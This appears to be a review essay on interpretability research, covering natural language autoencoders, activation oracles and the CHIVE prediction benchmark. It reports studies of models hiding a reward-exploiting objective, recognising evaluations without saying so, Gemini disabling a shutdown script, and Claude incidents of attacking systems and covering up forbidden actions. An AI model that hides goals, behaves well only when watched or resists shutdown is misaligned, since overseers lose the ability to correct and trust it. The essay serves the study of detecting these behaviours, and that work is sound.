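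Oracles can learn only from questions that researchers can already answer. NLAs avoid this restriction, but nobody checks their claims during training. Another advantage of NLAs is that nobody prompts them with a hypothesis. An oracle asked whether a model thinks the user is Russian can guess "yes", whereas a verbaliser that mentions Russian has had no such hint. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned some of their verbalisers into oracles, rewording a question changed the scores by about 10% in either direction.

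### Testing descriptions by editing them

An NLA can turn text back into activations, so researchers can edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on the couplet about the carrot. Haiku 3.5 had represented "rabbit" before it began the second line, and the NLA's description of Opus 4.6's activations at the line break also mentioned a rabbit.

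The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They then reconstructed an activation from each version of the description and added the difference between the two to the model's real activation at the line break. When this difference was scaled up enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were strange, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

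Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same method reliably made Haiku 3.5 write "mouse", with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planned rhyme. An NLA reads a single layer, so choosing the wrong layer could explain some of the failures.

In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference. It then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random push of the same kind. This result is harder to dismiss as pushing the model towards a particular word, because the edit contained no number for the model to copy. However, the original behaviour depended on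 small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

The best evidence from ordinary auditing work involved no editing and came from early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions had referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian after the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five such conversations, each involving a different language, the descriptions named the right language well before the model used it and hardly ever named others.

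This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated foreign-language prompts in the training data into English but left the responses in the original language, and they later found examples of this. The NLA's descriptions helped them decide where to look, but they could confirm the fault from the examples without trusting those descriptions.

### Themes are more reliable than details

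NLA descriptions also contain a lot of confabulation. To measure it, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary texts, such as one about Korean historical records, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check each verifiable claim against the text. Zhang and Turner (2026) report the resulting rates in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*.

| Kind of claim | Example | Share judged true |
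|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text concerns records of the Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Entity | It mentions a figure named Jungjong | 28% |
| Detail | It contains a particular quotation | 24% |

The most general claims were the most reliable, which is a clear exception to any simple rule that higher-level descriptions are harder to verify. False claims were usually still related to the subject. For example, one description named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* when the text was about Korean historical records but didn't mention that source.

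Part of the gap may exist because coarse claims are more likely to be right by chance. Scoring descriptions of the wrong text would show how much of the 64% comes from the activation. But an auditor deciding what to believe still does better with the themes.

All of these claims are about the text the model was reading. Nobody has measured how often an NLA is right when it describes what the model believes, suspects or intends, because there is no text to check that against. The results therefore apply to "higher level" only in the sense of leaving out detail, which is one of the term's two senses. They don't show whether "the model suspects a test" is more or less reliable than "the text mentions Jungjong".

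A claim is also more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim from a description tends to damage the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this effect is too noisy to use for judging individual claims.

### Better reconstruction, more confabulation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that confabulation stayed roughly level with further training, though training should have reduced it because true claims help the reconstructor more than false ones. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and found that confabulation increased. The correlation between FVE and their confabulation index was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus.

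The name of the index is a little misleading, because it averages the share of unsupported claims and the number of writing defects, each relative to its level after the warm start. Writing defects probably account for most of the rise. The share of unsupported claims rose by at most 11 percentage points, to around 80%, while defects rose by 0.71 to 1.00 per description, to about 1.5, roughly doubling or more. The correlations therefore don't measure confabulation alone.

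Lek and colleagues also tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76.3% and 92.6% of the NLAs' claims lacked support in the text. These figures are not directly comparable with the 64% accuracy for themes, because the two studies measured different things.

- **The claims.** Lek and colleagues give one figure for all claims together. Anthropic's own figures imply that 72% of claims about entities and 76% of claims about details were false, so the studies are fairly close if most claims are specific.
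- **The standard.** Lek and colleagues count a claim against the NLA if the text contradicts it or merely fails to support it. Their judge saw only the text up to the point where they took the activation. A correct description of what the model expected to come next could therefore count as unsupported.
- **The models and judges.** Anthropic's figures come from Opus 4.6, with Haiku 4.5 as the judge. The other figures come from much smaller models, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the judge.

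Zhang and Turner found the same decline in Qwen2.5-7B, where the share of plausible claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training. So confabulation increased in the small open models but not in the Claude models, and nobody has established whether size explains the difference.

The descriptions nevertheless became more informative. Lek and colleagues compared pairs of texts such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They gave a judge only a description and asked who had lent the book. Early on, the judge assigned about two to three times as much probability to the correct answer when given the right text's description as when given the other text's. Within a few hundred training steps, the ratio had risen to between three and eleven. A description can therefore convey who did what while getting many other things wrong.

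Zhang and Turner show that a high FVE does not mean an NLA's claims are true. They asked Claude to write false summaries for the warm start and then trained the NLA as usual. This NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal one, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. One reason may be that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA trained on only the final paragraph of each summary, which deals with the end of the text, still reached 0.67. A high FVE may therefore depend mostly on a small part of the description.

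### A different reward

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward. The reconstructor has to return a single activation, so its best possible score depends only on the average of the activations that fit the description. Some useful information doesn't affect that average.

Suppose an activation has length 1 and is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. Correctly describing it as horizontal rules out half of the possibilities, but it does not reduce the average squared error of a reconstructor that guesses "right". With the description, the error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, so the average is 2. Without it, the four possible errors are 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2.

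Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a blurred copy of the activation and has it remove the blur. If the blurred copy lies between "right" and "up", the word "horizontal" is now enough to identify the original as "right". The reward adds up how much the description helps at many levels of blur, from almost none to almost total.

| Model | Claims without support, usual training | With Flow-NLA | Writing defects, usual training | With Flow-NLA |
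|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 1.63 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 1.38 | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 1.50 | 0.75 |

The descriptions stayed about as informative. A judge could identify properties of the text from them almost as well as before, but it became slightly worse at predicting how two of the three models would respond. Flow-NLA mainly stops the descriptions from getting worse after the warm start, and most claims still lack support. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward can also favour false wording if it helps recover the activation.

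### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a reward based on reconstruction checks the wrong property. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor needs information that identifies it, but that information doesn't have to include what the activation does.

In their example, a description links a state to apologetic vocabulary such as "sorry", then adds that the model is using the state to break bad news gently. The first half identifies the state, and the second half explains its role. If the first half is enough to rebuild the activation, the second could be missing, or replaced with a false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, without affecting the score. If the second half does affect the reconstruction, it raises the score when it moves the result closer to the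 target, whether or not it is true.

Deleting a false claim that was related to the text lowered the score more than deleting an unrelated one, which is consistent with the score measuring closeness to the text rather than truth. The NLA that Zhang and Turner trained on false summaries is stronger evidence for this, because it reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal one.

A clause that doesn't help the reconstructor is probably less likely to survive training than their example suggests. Zhang and Turner added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary in the warm start. The verbaliser learned to repeat it, but joint training removed it completely in fewer than 100 steps. Descriptions have a limited length, so training favours dropping words that the reconstructor can't use. A clause about the model's reasons that survives training may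 well carry information about the activation, but it can still be false, because a consistent mistake can carry information too.

When researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", the model's rhyme changed, and when they changed "reward" to "penalty", its choice of number changed. These steering results seem to be a counterexample, but Šekrst and Geld reply that the edited word selects a different region of the activation space, and that the reconstructor would have responded the same way to any word that selected that region. The evidence that the state matters comes from observing the model's output, a separate test from reconstruction.

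I think this reply is right about the score, but it concedes a lot about NLAs. The same tool that writes a description also makes it fairly easy to test one. The conclusions such a test supports depend on which words the researchers edit. In the rhyme experiment, they replaced the animal and the words around it, so the result supports the claim that the line break carries information about the last word. They did not edit anything that distinguishes a plan from an expectation. The description was mostly a prediction of how the poem would continue, which a model could make without planning anything.

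The reward experiment comes closer to testing a claim about belief. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take it as evidence that the description captured what the model believed about its situation before it chose a number. Šekrst and Geld suggest a weaker reading, that the added vector works like a new line in the prompt saying that even numbers are penalized. The state would then affect the choice, but the result would be the same whether that state was a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers.

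They propose applying the editing test to the explanatory clause. If changing the clause doesn't change the reconstruction, the score doesn't support the clause. If the reconstruction does change, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether the model behaves as the clause implies. They would also like NLAs to report identifying and explanatory claims separately, and auditors to demand more evidence when a mistake would have serious consequences. None of this requires a new kind of tool, but someone still has to decide what behavior to expect if "the model is breaking bad news gently" is true. Even a well-tested description covers only one layer at one token, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that NLAs can't currently reveal the algorithm a model uses.

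### Does the model suspect a test?

Safety researchers especially want to know when a model recognises an evaluation without saying so, because it might behave better than in ordinary use. In one test, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer called Kyle was about to shut it down and was having an affair. The model chose not to blackmail him, and its written reasoning didn't mention a test. But the NLA described the model's internal state with the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

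Because nobody can look up what the model believed, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should make it more or less suspicious that it was being evaluated, and checked whether the descriptions changed accordingly. For each conversation, they took descriptions of 50 random tokens from the model's responses and counted the model as aware if any of those descriptions referred to an evaluation.

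- **Tests against real use.** They flagged only 2 of 50 real coding conversations, both of which were about designing evaluations. On 10 of 16 evaluations, they flagged more than 5% of conversations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test.
- **Steering.** They pushed the model's activations towards or away from the pattern for "this is a test". On all six evaluations they tried, the rate moved in the expected direction.
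- **Realistic prompts.** They rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like ordinary requests. An exam question in chemistry became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The rate fell or stayed the same every time, though several of the differences were within the noise.

The comparison with real conversations is essential because the model counts as aware of an evaluation if any of 50 descriptions mentions one, which makes false alarms likely. If one description in a thousand wrongly mentioned an evaluation, and these errors were independent, the model would be counted as aware by mistake in about 5% of conversations.

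Together, the three results are good evidence that the descriptions respond to something that differs between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld point out that this difference need not be a belief about being tested. A state that represented "this prompt looks artificial" or "this is in exam format" would probably respond the same way to all three changes. A prompt that looked artificial but clearly came from a real user would help separate these possibilities.

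In the blackmail test, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected this suspicion. Most of the 50 randomly chosen tokens fell outside the relevant passage, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. The researchers recommend using the NLA's detection rate only to compare conditions, not to estimate how often the model suspects a test.

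Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tried to create the missing ground truth. They trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to put the sign § in its answer whenever it believed it was being evaluated, and not to mention evaluation in its reasoning. On one set of harmful requests, the model used the sign in 5% of its answers, and in 94% when they told it in the prompt that this was an evaluation. When they told it that this was not an evaluation, the rate was below 1% on every dataset on which they steered the model.

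They then checked whether three kinds of tool could predict the sign from earlier activations without having learned what it meant. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best activation oracle had a median score of 0.63 over four datasets, and the best probe scored 0.66. The best version of the Jacobian lens, a method that translates activations into words the model is likely to output, scored 0.72.

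Some of the failure may be due to the label, because the model used the sign on almost every multiple-choice exam question but rarely on tasks where it acted as an agent, even when told in the prompt that it was being evaluated. Donnelly and colleagues did not test NLAs, so their results don't contradict those from Opus 4.6. But they suggest that a method which responds to the right changes on average may not be reliable on a single conversation.

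### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

The version of Haiku 3.5 that exploits the biases of reward models provides a test with a known answer. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and hide that it was doing so.

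Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to find out what was wrong with this model. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the model encoded knowledge of the biases as a documented phenomenon, not just notice that it added chocolate to recipes. Agents with an NLA could do this without seeing any training data, but a sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and found the phrase "known reward model biases" in the NLA's descriptions.

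The advantage depended on the circumstances. Agents that could search only the documents from pretraining soon found the invented study by themselves, and the NLA was almost a distraction. Agents also didn't find significantly more odd behaviours with the NLA. An NLA trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular biases but not reward models, so an auditor who had used only that layer might have missed the objective.

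The source of the crucial phrase is also unclear. The verbaliser started as a copy of the suspect model, so its own weights already contained information about the study. It might have decoded that information from the activation, or the activation might only have triggered recall from its own weights. Either way, the auditor learns that the suspect model contains the information, but only the first case would show that the information was active while the model was recommending chocolate.

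### Whose knowledge is it?

Researchers had noticed this problem before NLAs existed. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested earlier methods on simple factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. With a Llama model, a verbaliser trained in much the same way as an activation oracle was right 64% of the time, and so was the Llama model itself when given only the original text and the question. With a Ministral model, the verbaliser scored 61%, while the model given only the text and question scored 68%.

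The activations were therefore unnecessary for these tests. Li and colleagues showed that another model could roughly reconstruct the input text from the activations, so a verbaliser might do this implicitly and then answer from what it learned in its own training. They also tested a verbaliser that had learned facts the target model had not. It often answered with those facts, as if the target had learned them too.

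A fair test therefore needs information that is missing from the text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes this point formally. Under its definition, a reader of activations can outperform a reader of the conversation only on information that the conversation does not contain, such as a secret the model learned in fine-tuning.

Taboo models nearly meet this requirement, and NLAs do moderately well on them. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs, without retraining them, to twelve such models, and the descriptions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the Taboo model's and had the NLA describe the difference, which recovered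 the word for most of the models. Hints make the task easier, though, because a verbaliser that can reconstruct a good hint may be able to guess the word.

### Confident answers and blind spots

Activation oracles are right only some of the time, so an auditor needs to know which answers to trust. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested four oracles on the Taboo task, where they were right in 17% to 65% of cases. Asking an oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 did not help identify the correct answers. In one pair of examples, an oracle gave 100 to both a correct and an incorrect answer, and one of the four oracles was on average more confident when it was wrong.

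Asking the same question twenty times worked much better. In the same pair, the correct answer came up in 75% of attempts and the incorrect one in 10%. If the auditor could list the possible words in advance, having the oracle score each one worked best and also made its answers more accurate. But an auditor looking for an unknown objective usually has no such list.

An auditor is more likely to overlook a missing answer than a wrong one, which can at least be checked. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on the activations of particular Taboo models to try to make the oracles better at reading those models. An oracle trained on the original model named the secret word in 94% of cases. The figure was 71% for oracles trained on a Taboo model with a different word, and only 35% for those trained on a Taboo model with the same word.

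A probe could still find the word inside the oracle, so the oracle had apparently learned not to report something that was present throughout its training. The effect was smaller for Taboo models that had learned to refuse questions about their secret, though these models were harder for every oracle to read. Even so, an auditor who retrained an oracle on a suspect model could make the oracle worse at finding what that model was hiding.

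## Judging descriptions by what they predict

An auditor who cannot check a description against a model's activations can still test what it predicts. For example, if a misleading variable name caused a model's mistake, renaming the variable should prevent the mistake. An explanation meets this standard, called *counterfactual simulatability*, if it helps an observer predict what the model would do with a different input. Anyone who can send prompts to the model can apply the standard, without an alignment map or access to the weights.

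*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applied this standard to thousands of claims about what language models did in ordinary conversations. It also tested whether three interpretability tools make such predictions more accurate. All four researchers had helped develop activation oracles, natural language autoencoders (NLAs) or both, so they had no obvious reason to want the tools to fail.

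### Why a model misread a function

One of their cases involves Gemma-3-27B, a language model from Google. A user asked it to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. Gemma usually traced these steps correctly but then gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9. Rounding down gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 makes the true range 2 to 11.

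An investigating model edited the prompt in various ways and had Gemma answer each version 30 times.

| Change to the prompt | Answers with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% |
| Rename the parameters "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 43% |
| Rename them "range" and "offset" | 20% |
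| Rename only "max" | 17% |
| Rename them "a" and "b" | 3% |

The investigator concluded that names suggesting the two ends of a range override the arithmetic. The experiments support this well, because they rule out the rest of the script as the cause and show that the error becomes rarer as the names suggest a range less strongly.

But this conclusion only relates inputs to outputs. Karvonen and colleagues define an explanation as a claim about behaviour that experiments can test, and explicitly exclude claims about the model's internal computation. Every row of the table is consistent with Gemma recalling a stock summary for functions with these parameter names, and also with Gemma computing the right range and then discarding it.

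### From one mistake to a benchmark

CHIVE, the system that produced this case, first has a target model answer each of several thousand prompts 30 times. Claude Opus 4.6 then reads the answers, flags unexpected behaviour, and runs about 10 to 15 experiments like those in the table for each behaviour it flagged. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the explanation. One investigation costs about two dollars.

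The researchers use only the measured results and don't assume the explanations are correct, because many of them probably contain mistakes. They turn the results into claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". They count a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and as false if it changed the rate by at most 15, and they discard everything in between. The false claims are usually plausible because they come from hypotheses that the investigator thought worth testing.

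They then removed claims with a vague mechanism, claims that a second run did not reproduce, and edits that changed several things at once. For Gemma, this left 1,294 of 4,433 claims.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, acted as the predictor, reading a conversation and a claim and estimating the probability that the claim was true. The baseline predictor had only this text, while the others could also call one tool up to five times.

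- The **activation oracle** answered questions about a chosen part of the conversation.
- The **NLA** described the activations at up to 32 tokens per call.
- The **sparse autoencoder** listed the 15 most active features at up to 32 tokens per call, with a short label for each.

The score is the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. The researchers repeated the test with predictors from OpenAI and Google.

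| What the predictor had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Text and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Text and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Text and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and two tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools also did not help on a second target model, on the unfiltered claims, or on a model that writes out its reasoning. The researchers had Claude Fable 5 spend a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool, but the tools still did not help.

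### Why the tools did not help

The predictors did use the tools' output, and sometimes benefited. In one case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The predictor had to estimate the probability that Gemma would change its answer if the prompt required the chatbot to reply in natural language. The NLA's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that can generate text from those that can't. The predictor therefore lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25, and Gemma kept recommending models of the same kind.

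Losses elsewhere offset these gains. With the NLA, the predictor more often predicted that an edit would make no difference. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

A true claim links the part of the prompt that the edit changes to the behaviour. The tools' output nearly always mentioned both but hardly ever connected them. Of the 479 true claims the researchers examined, only three had an NLA description that stated the connection. Vaguer hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but the predictor already had nearly all of that information from the text, and adding the hints to its estimates raised the score by 0.001.

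This is compatible with the same tools' success on models trained to keep a secret. A Taboo model's secret word is active inside the model but appears nowhere in the conversation, so an auditor only has to notice that it is out of place. The cause of Gemma's mistake about the function is visible in the prompt, but so are many other things, and a list of what is active doesn't show the auditor which of them is responsible.

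The benchmark excludes some of the best methods. Predictors were not allowed to change activations, because steering a model comes close to running the experiment whose result they must predict. That ruled out editing an NLA's description and observing the effect, which is the strongest test of an NLA. Karvonen and colleagues also did not try methods that use the weights, such as circuit tracing, which might have supplied the missing connections. No one knows the highest score a predictor could reach, since some edits may have effects that nobody can foresee.

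Defenders of NLAs often say that NLAs are meant to suggest hypotheses, which researchers then test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues checked how much help auditors need in coming up with hypotheses. They took four strange behaviours from the research that introduced NLAs, described each to two older Claude models, and asked for their five best guesses at its cause. One behaviour was answering English prompts in Russian, which was caused by badly translated training data. Opus 4.1 included this cause in its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did in six. Both models succeeded in at least six of ten attempts for every behaviour.

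This weakens the case for NLAs as a source of ideas, but the test may be too easy. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes and could have included helpful details without meaning to. One of the four causes, the planned rhyme, had been in print since 2025 and may have been in Opus 4.5's training data. Three guesses also leave an auditor with three things to check, whereas the NLA's early mentions of Russian were already some evidence for one of them.

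### Predicting well without looking inside

Karvonen and colleagues also used the claims as training data. They trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to judge whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. On new investigations, both models came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's score from the same text.

Some of this skill carried over to a task that was not part of the training. Users described a quarrel and added their own opinion of who was to blame, and the model gave its verdict. The researchers asked the model whether its verdict would change without the user's opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered yes. Afterwards, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it had not. The larger model did much worse and answered yes in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered.

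A model's skill at predicting its own behaviour seems to come from training on many examples of that behaviour rather than from access to its own internal states. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same claims about Qwen3-8B, and trained Qwen on claims about Llama. Each model predicted the other's behaviour about as well as that model predicted its own, even though Llama had no access to Qwen's activations. Earlier researchers did find an advantage for self-prediction with the same pair of models on a narrower task, so this result may change with more training data.

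Training helped most where nobody could describe the mechanism clearly. The trained Qwen3-8B outscored Opus 4.8 on the vague claims that the filter had removed (0.848 to 0.822), but the two models were level on the clearer claims. Evidently, a predictor can learn regularities that no person or model has put into words.

Training the models to write explanations worked less well. When other models used these explanations to predict the effects of edits, the weakest models improved but the strongest became less accurate. The explanations described specific experiments confidently and were often wrong, which misled the stronger models. How much an explanation helps also depends on the task. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* reports that models' explanations helped users predict how the models would summarise news, but helped much less with medical suggestions.

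### Descriptions that agree until the input changes

Testing predictions can expose a wrong description only on inputs where it and the right description predict different outputs. In one investigation, a user gave Qwen3-8B a list of 14 television shows and asked it to pick two and write a story about them. *Phineas and Ferb* was first on the list, and the model picked it in all 30 responses. The model's written reasoning attributed the choice to the show's popularity. "It picks a famous show" and "it picks the first show" both predict this perfectly, and both would still do so however many times someone repeated the request or changed the kind of story.

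The investigator then moved the show to the end of the list, and the model picked it in 4 of 30 responses, about as often as if it were picking two shows at random. Fame therefore doesn't explain the original choice, though it may still have some effect, since a model that favours the top of a list should pick the last show less often than chance.

The two descriptions could also look almost equally good on a large test set. Suppose that 95 out of 100 lists happened to start with the most famous show and the model always picked the first. The description in terms of fame would then be right about those 95 lists and wrong only about the other five, and most people would accept it.

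A case involving Twitch, a live video site, shows that an interpretability tool can favour the wrong description. A user asked what kinds of goals streamers set, without naming a streamer, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". This is a famous streamer's name, but it was also the default value for a different tool in the prompt. From the text alone, the predictor gave a probability of 0.56 that changing this default would affect the lookup. After reading the NLA's descriptions, which mentioned famous streamers, it lowered its estimate to 0.32. When the researchers changed the default, Gemma stopped looking up xqc.

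The NLA may have described the activation correctly, since Gemma may well have represented the name as a famous streamer's after copying it. The predictor's mistake was to assume that what Gemma represented was the reason for what it did. Even the correct description, that Gemma copied the default, does not explain the mechanism, because the experiment does not show how Gemma found the name or why it copied from the wrong tool.

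### When the description is about what a model wants

The same approach can test mental descriptions. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. The model was solving a series of maths problems and was told that it would be shut down before finishing them. It could prevent this by disabling a script, and sometimes did so even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown.

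One description of why Gemini sometimes resisted shutdown is that it wanted to survive. Another is that it had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and sometimes prioritized the first. Both predict the resistance. Their predictions differ when the prompt makes clear that the shutdown takes absolute priority, because a model that wanted to survive would still have a reason to resist. Gemini always allowed the shutdown when given that instruction. The researchers got the idea from its written reasoning and did not need to examine its internals.

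The philosophers Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that claims about mental states need behavioural evidence, and this case fits their view. Finding a pattern in the activations labelled "self-preservation" would have been weaker evidence than testing the effect of an extra sentence in the prompt. But the experiment is better at ruling out one mental description than establishing another. Nanda and colleagues conclude that Gemini was "simply confused", which is also a mental description, and the evidence for it is that clearer instructions solved the problem.

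Behavioural evidence is harder to get when descriptions differ only in what they predict for situations researchers can't reproduce. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% on Anthropic's existing alignment tests. "It behaves well" and "it behaves well when it recognises a test" both predict this result, and they make the same prediction for any test the model recognises. Their predictions differ for ordinary use, which a test can only imitate.

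Researchers at Anthropic, led by Jack Lindsey, therefore changed the model instead of the prompt. They edited its activations to subtract a pattern associated with recognising tests, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. This is good evidence against the simpler description, provided that the pattern does represent test recognition and that subtracting it didn't disturb the model in some other way. According to Nanda and colleagues, the method only partly solved the problem, so 8% may also be too low.

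Testing predictions can therefore replace much of mechanistic verification when researchers have thought of the rival descriptions and can create an input for which those descriptions predict different outcomes. In the television show and shutdown examples, one edit was enough. With Sonnet 4.5, researchers had to intervene on the activations to create the missing condition.

### Practical tasks or complete understanding

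Nanda and colleagues want the whole field to judge its methods by practical results. They recommend *proxy tasks*, which are objective tasks, done on today's models, that are chosen to track progress towards a larger safety goal. They also recommend trying simple methods first, such as reading the model's reasoning or changing the prompt, as they did in the shutdown case.

Their argument draws on their work with sparse autoencoders, which occupied them for much of 2024. They measured progress by how accurately a few features could reconstruct an activation. They now think this taught them little, because nobody knew how small the error had to be for the features to be useful. They learned far more by testing whether a probe built from a few readable features would hold up better on unfamiliar data than other probes. They had expected it to, but it mostly did not. They still consider sparse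 autoencoders powerful for finding things nobody was looking for.

They acknowledge that a score on a proxy task can also mislead. Their example is a lie detector that reacts only when a model openly states that it should lie. It could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss every case of strategic deception. Two descriptions of the detector itself, "it detects lies" and "it detects admissions of lying", also agree on familiar inputs.

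The essay *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that this danger is built into the approach. Interpretability research competes on the same tasks as methods that ignore the model's internals, but has overhead that those methods don't. The work that survives is then whatever beat the baseline, whether or not anyone understood more. Researchers can in theory measure understanding and performance separately, but according to the essay, the performance measure displaces the other in practice. The essay cites NLAs as a method that fails by both standards, because researchers can't trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may be invented.

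The CHIVE results partly support this verdict on NLAs, which confabulate and did not improve predictions. But NLAs did help researchers find faulty training data, a benefit that the CHIVE score doesn't measure. The researchers also needed the baseline criticized in the essay to see how little the tools added.

The essay concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the score, but this ignores tasks that measure understanding. Nanda and colleagues mention an experiment in which one group trained a model to have a hidden goal and another group, who had not been told the goal, tried to find it. They would also accept, as a test of understanding, any falsifiable prediction that follows from an account of how a model works. One such prediction is that a model will answer "Sacramento" after researchers swap features.

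A commenter on the original post raises a different objection, that scientists can hardly ever foresee the uses of their most important discoveries. Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and they want some of the field to continue it. But they think it already gets too much attention because researchers enjoy it.

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is more optimistic about complete understanding. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he disputes the common view that single neurons are hard to interpret because networks pack unrelated concepts into each one. Much of the evidence for that view came from InceptionV1, an early image model with almost no readable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata attributes this to flaws in the model's architecture and to weak tools. He reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that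 layer are easy to interpret in a model with a better architecture but the same size and training data.

If this also holds for large language models, as he believes, researchers could study the original network directly and avoid the errors that come from replacing it with a more readable substitute. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. Something easy to interpret can still be misinterpreted, as the mislabelled feature for sums ending in 5 showed, so a neuron's label still has to predict what happens when someone changes that neuron.

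Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue for working from the top down, starting with a model's large-scale behaviour and representations, because simple accounts of its mechanisms miss rare cases. The tests on simulated systems support their premise, since random trials were slow to expose rare errors. But top-down descriptions can also miss rare cases. For example, "it reaches the coin" was right in every CoinRun training level but often wrong when the coin was moved.

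Jacob Steinhardt favours training AI assistants to do interpretability work. CHIVE could supply training data for these assistants, and the first results suggest rewarding them for accurate predictions. Models that practised predicting the outcomes of experiments got better at it, while models that learned to imitate written explanations became persuasive enough to mislead strong readers.

Anthropic's interpretability team now does more practical work, but it is less attached to proxy tasks. According to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful during the research. In his December 2026 update, Lindsey writes that the team wants its research to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Much of the team's research is investigating incidents in which Claude did something unwanted, such as attacking real computer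 systems or trying to cover up actions it was not allowed to take.

These investigations, he writes, often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which factors in its situation drove the decision. Investigators can test which factors mattered by rerunning the incident with one factor changed, as CHIVE does, if they can reconstruct the situation closely enough. To find out what the model was "thinking", they have to rely on a reading of its activations, which is much harder to check.
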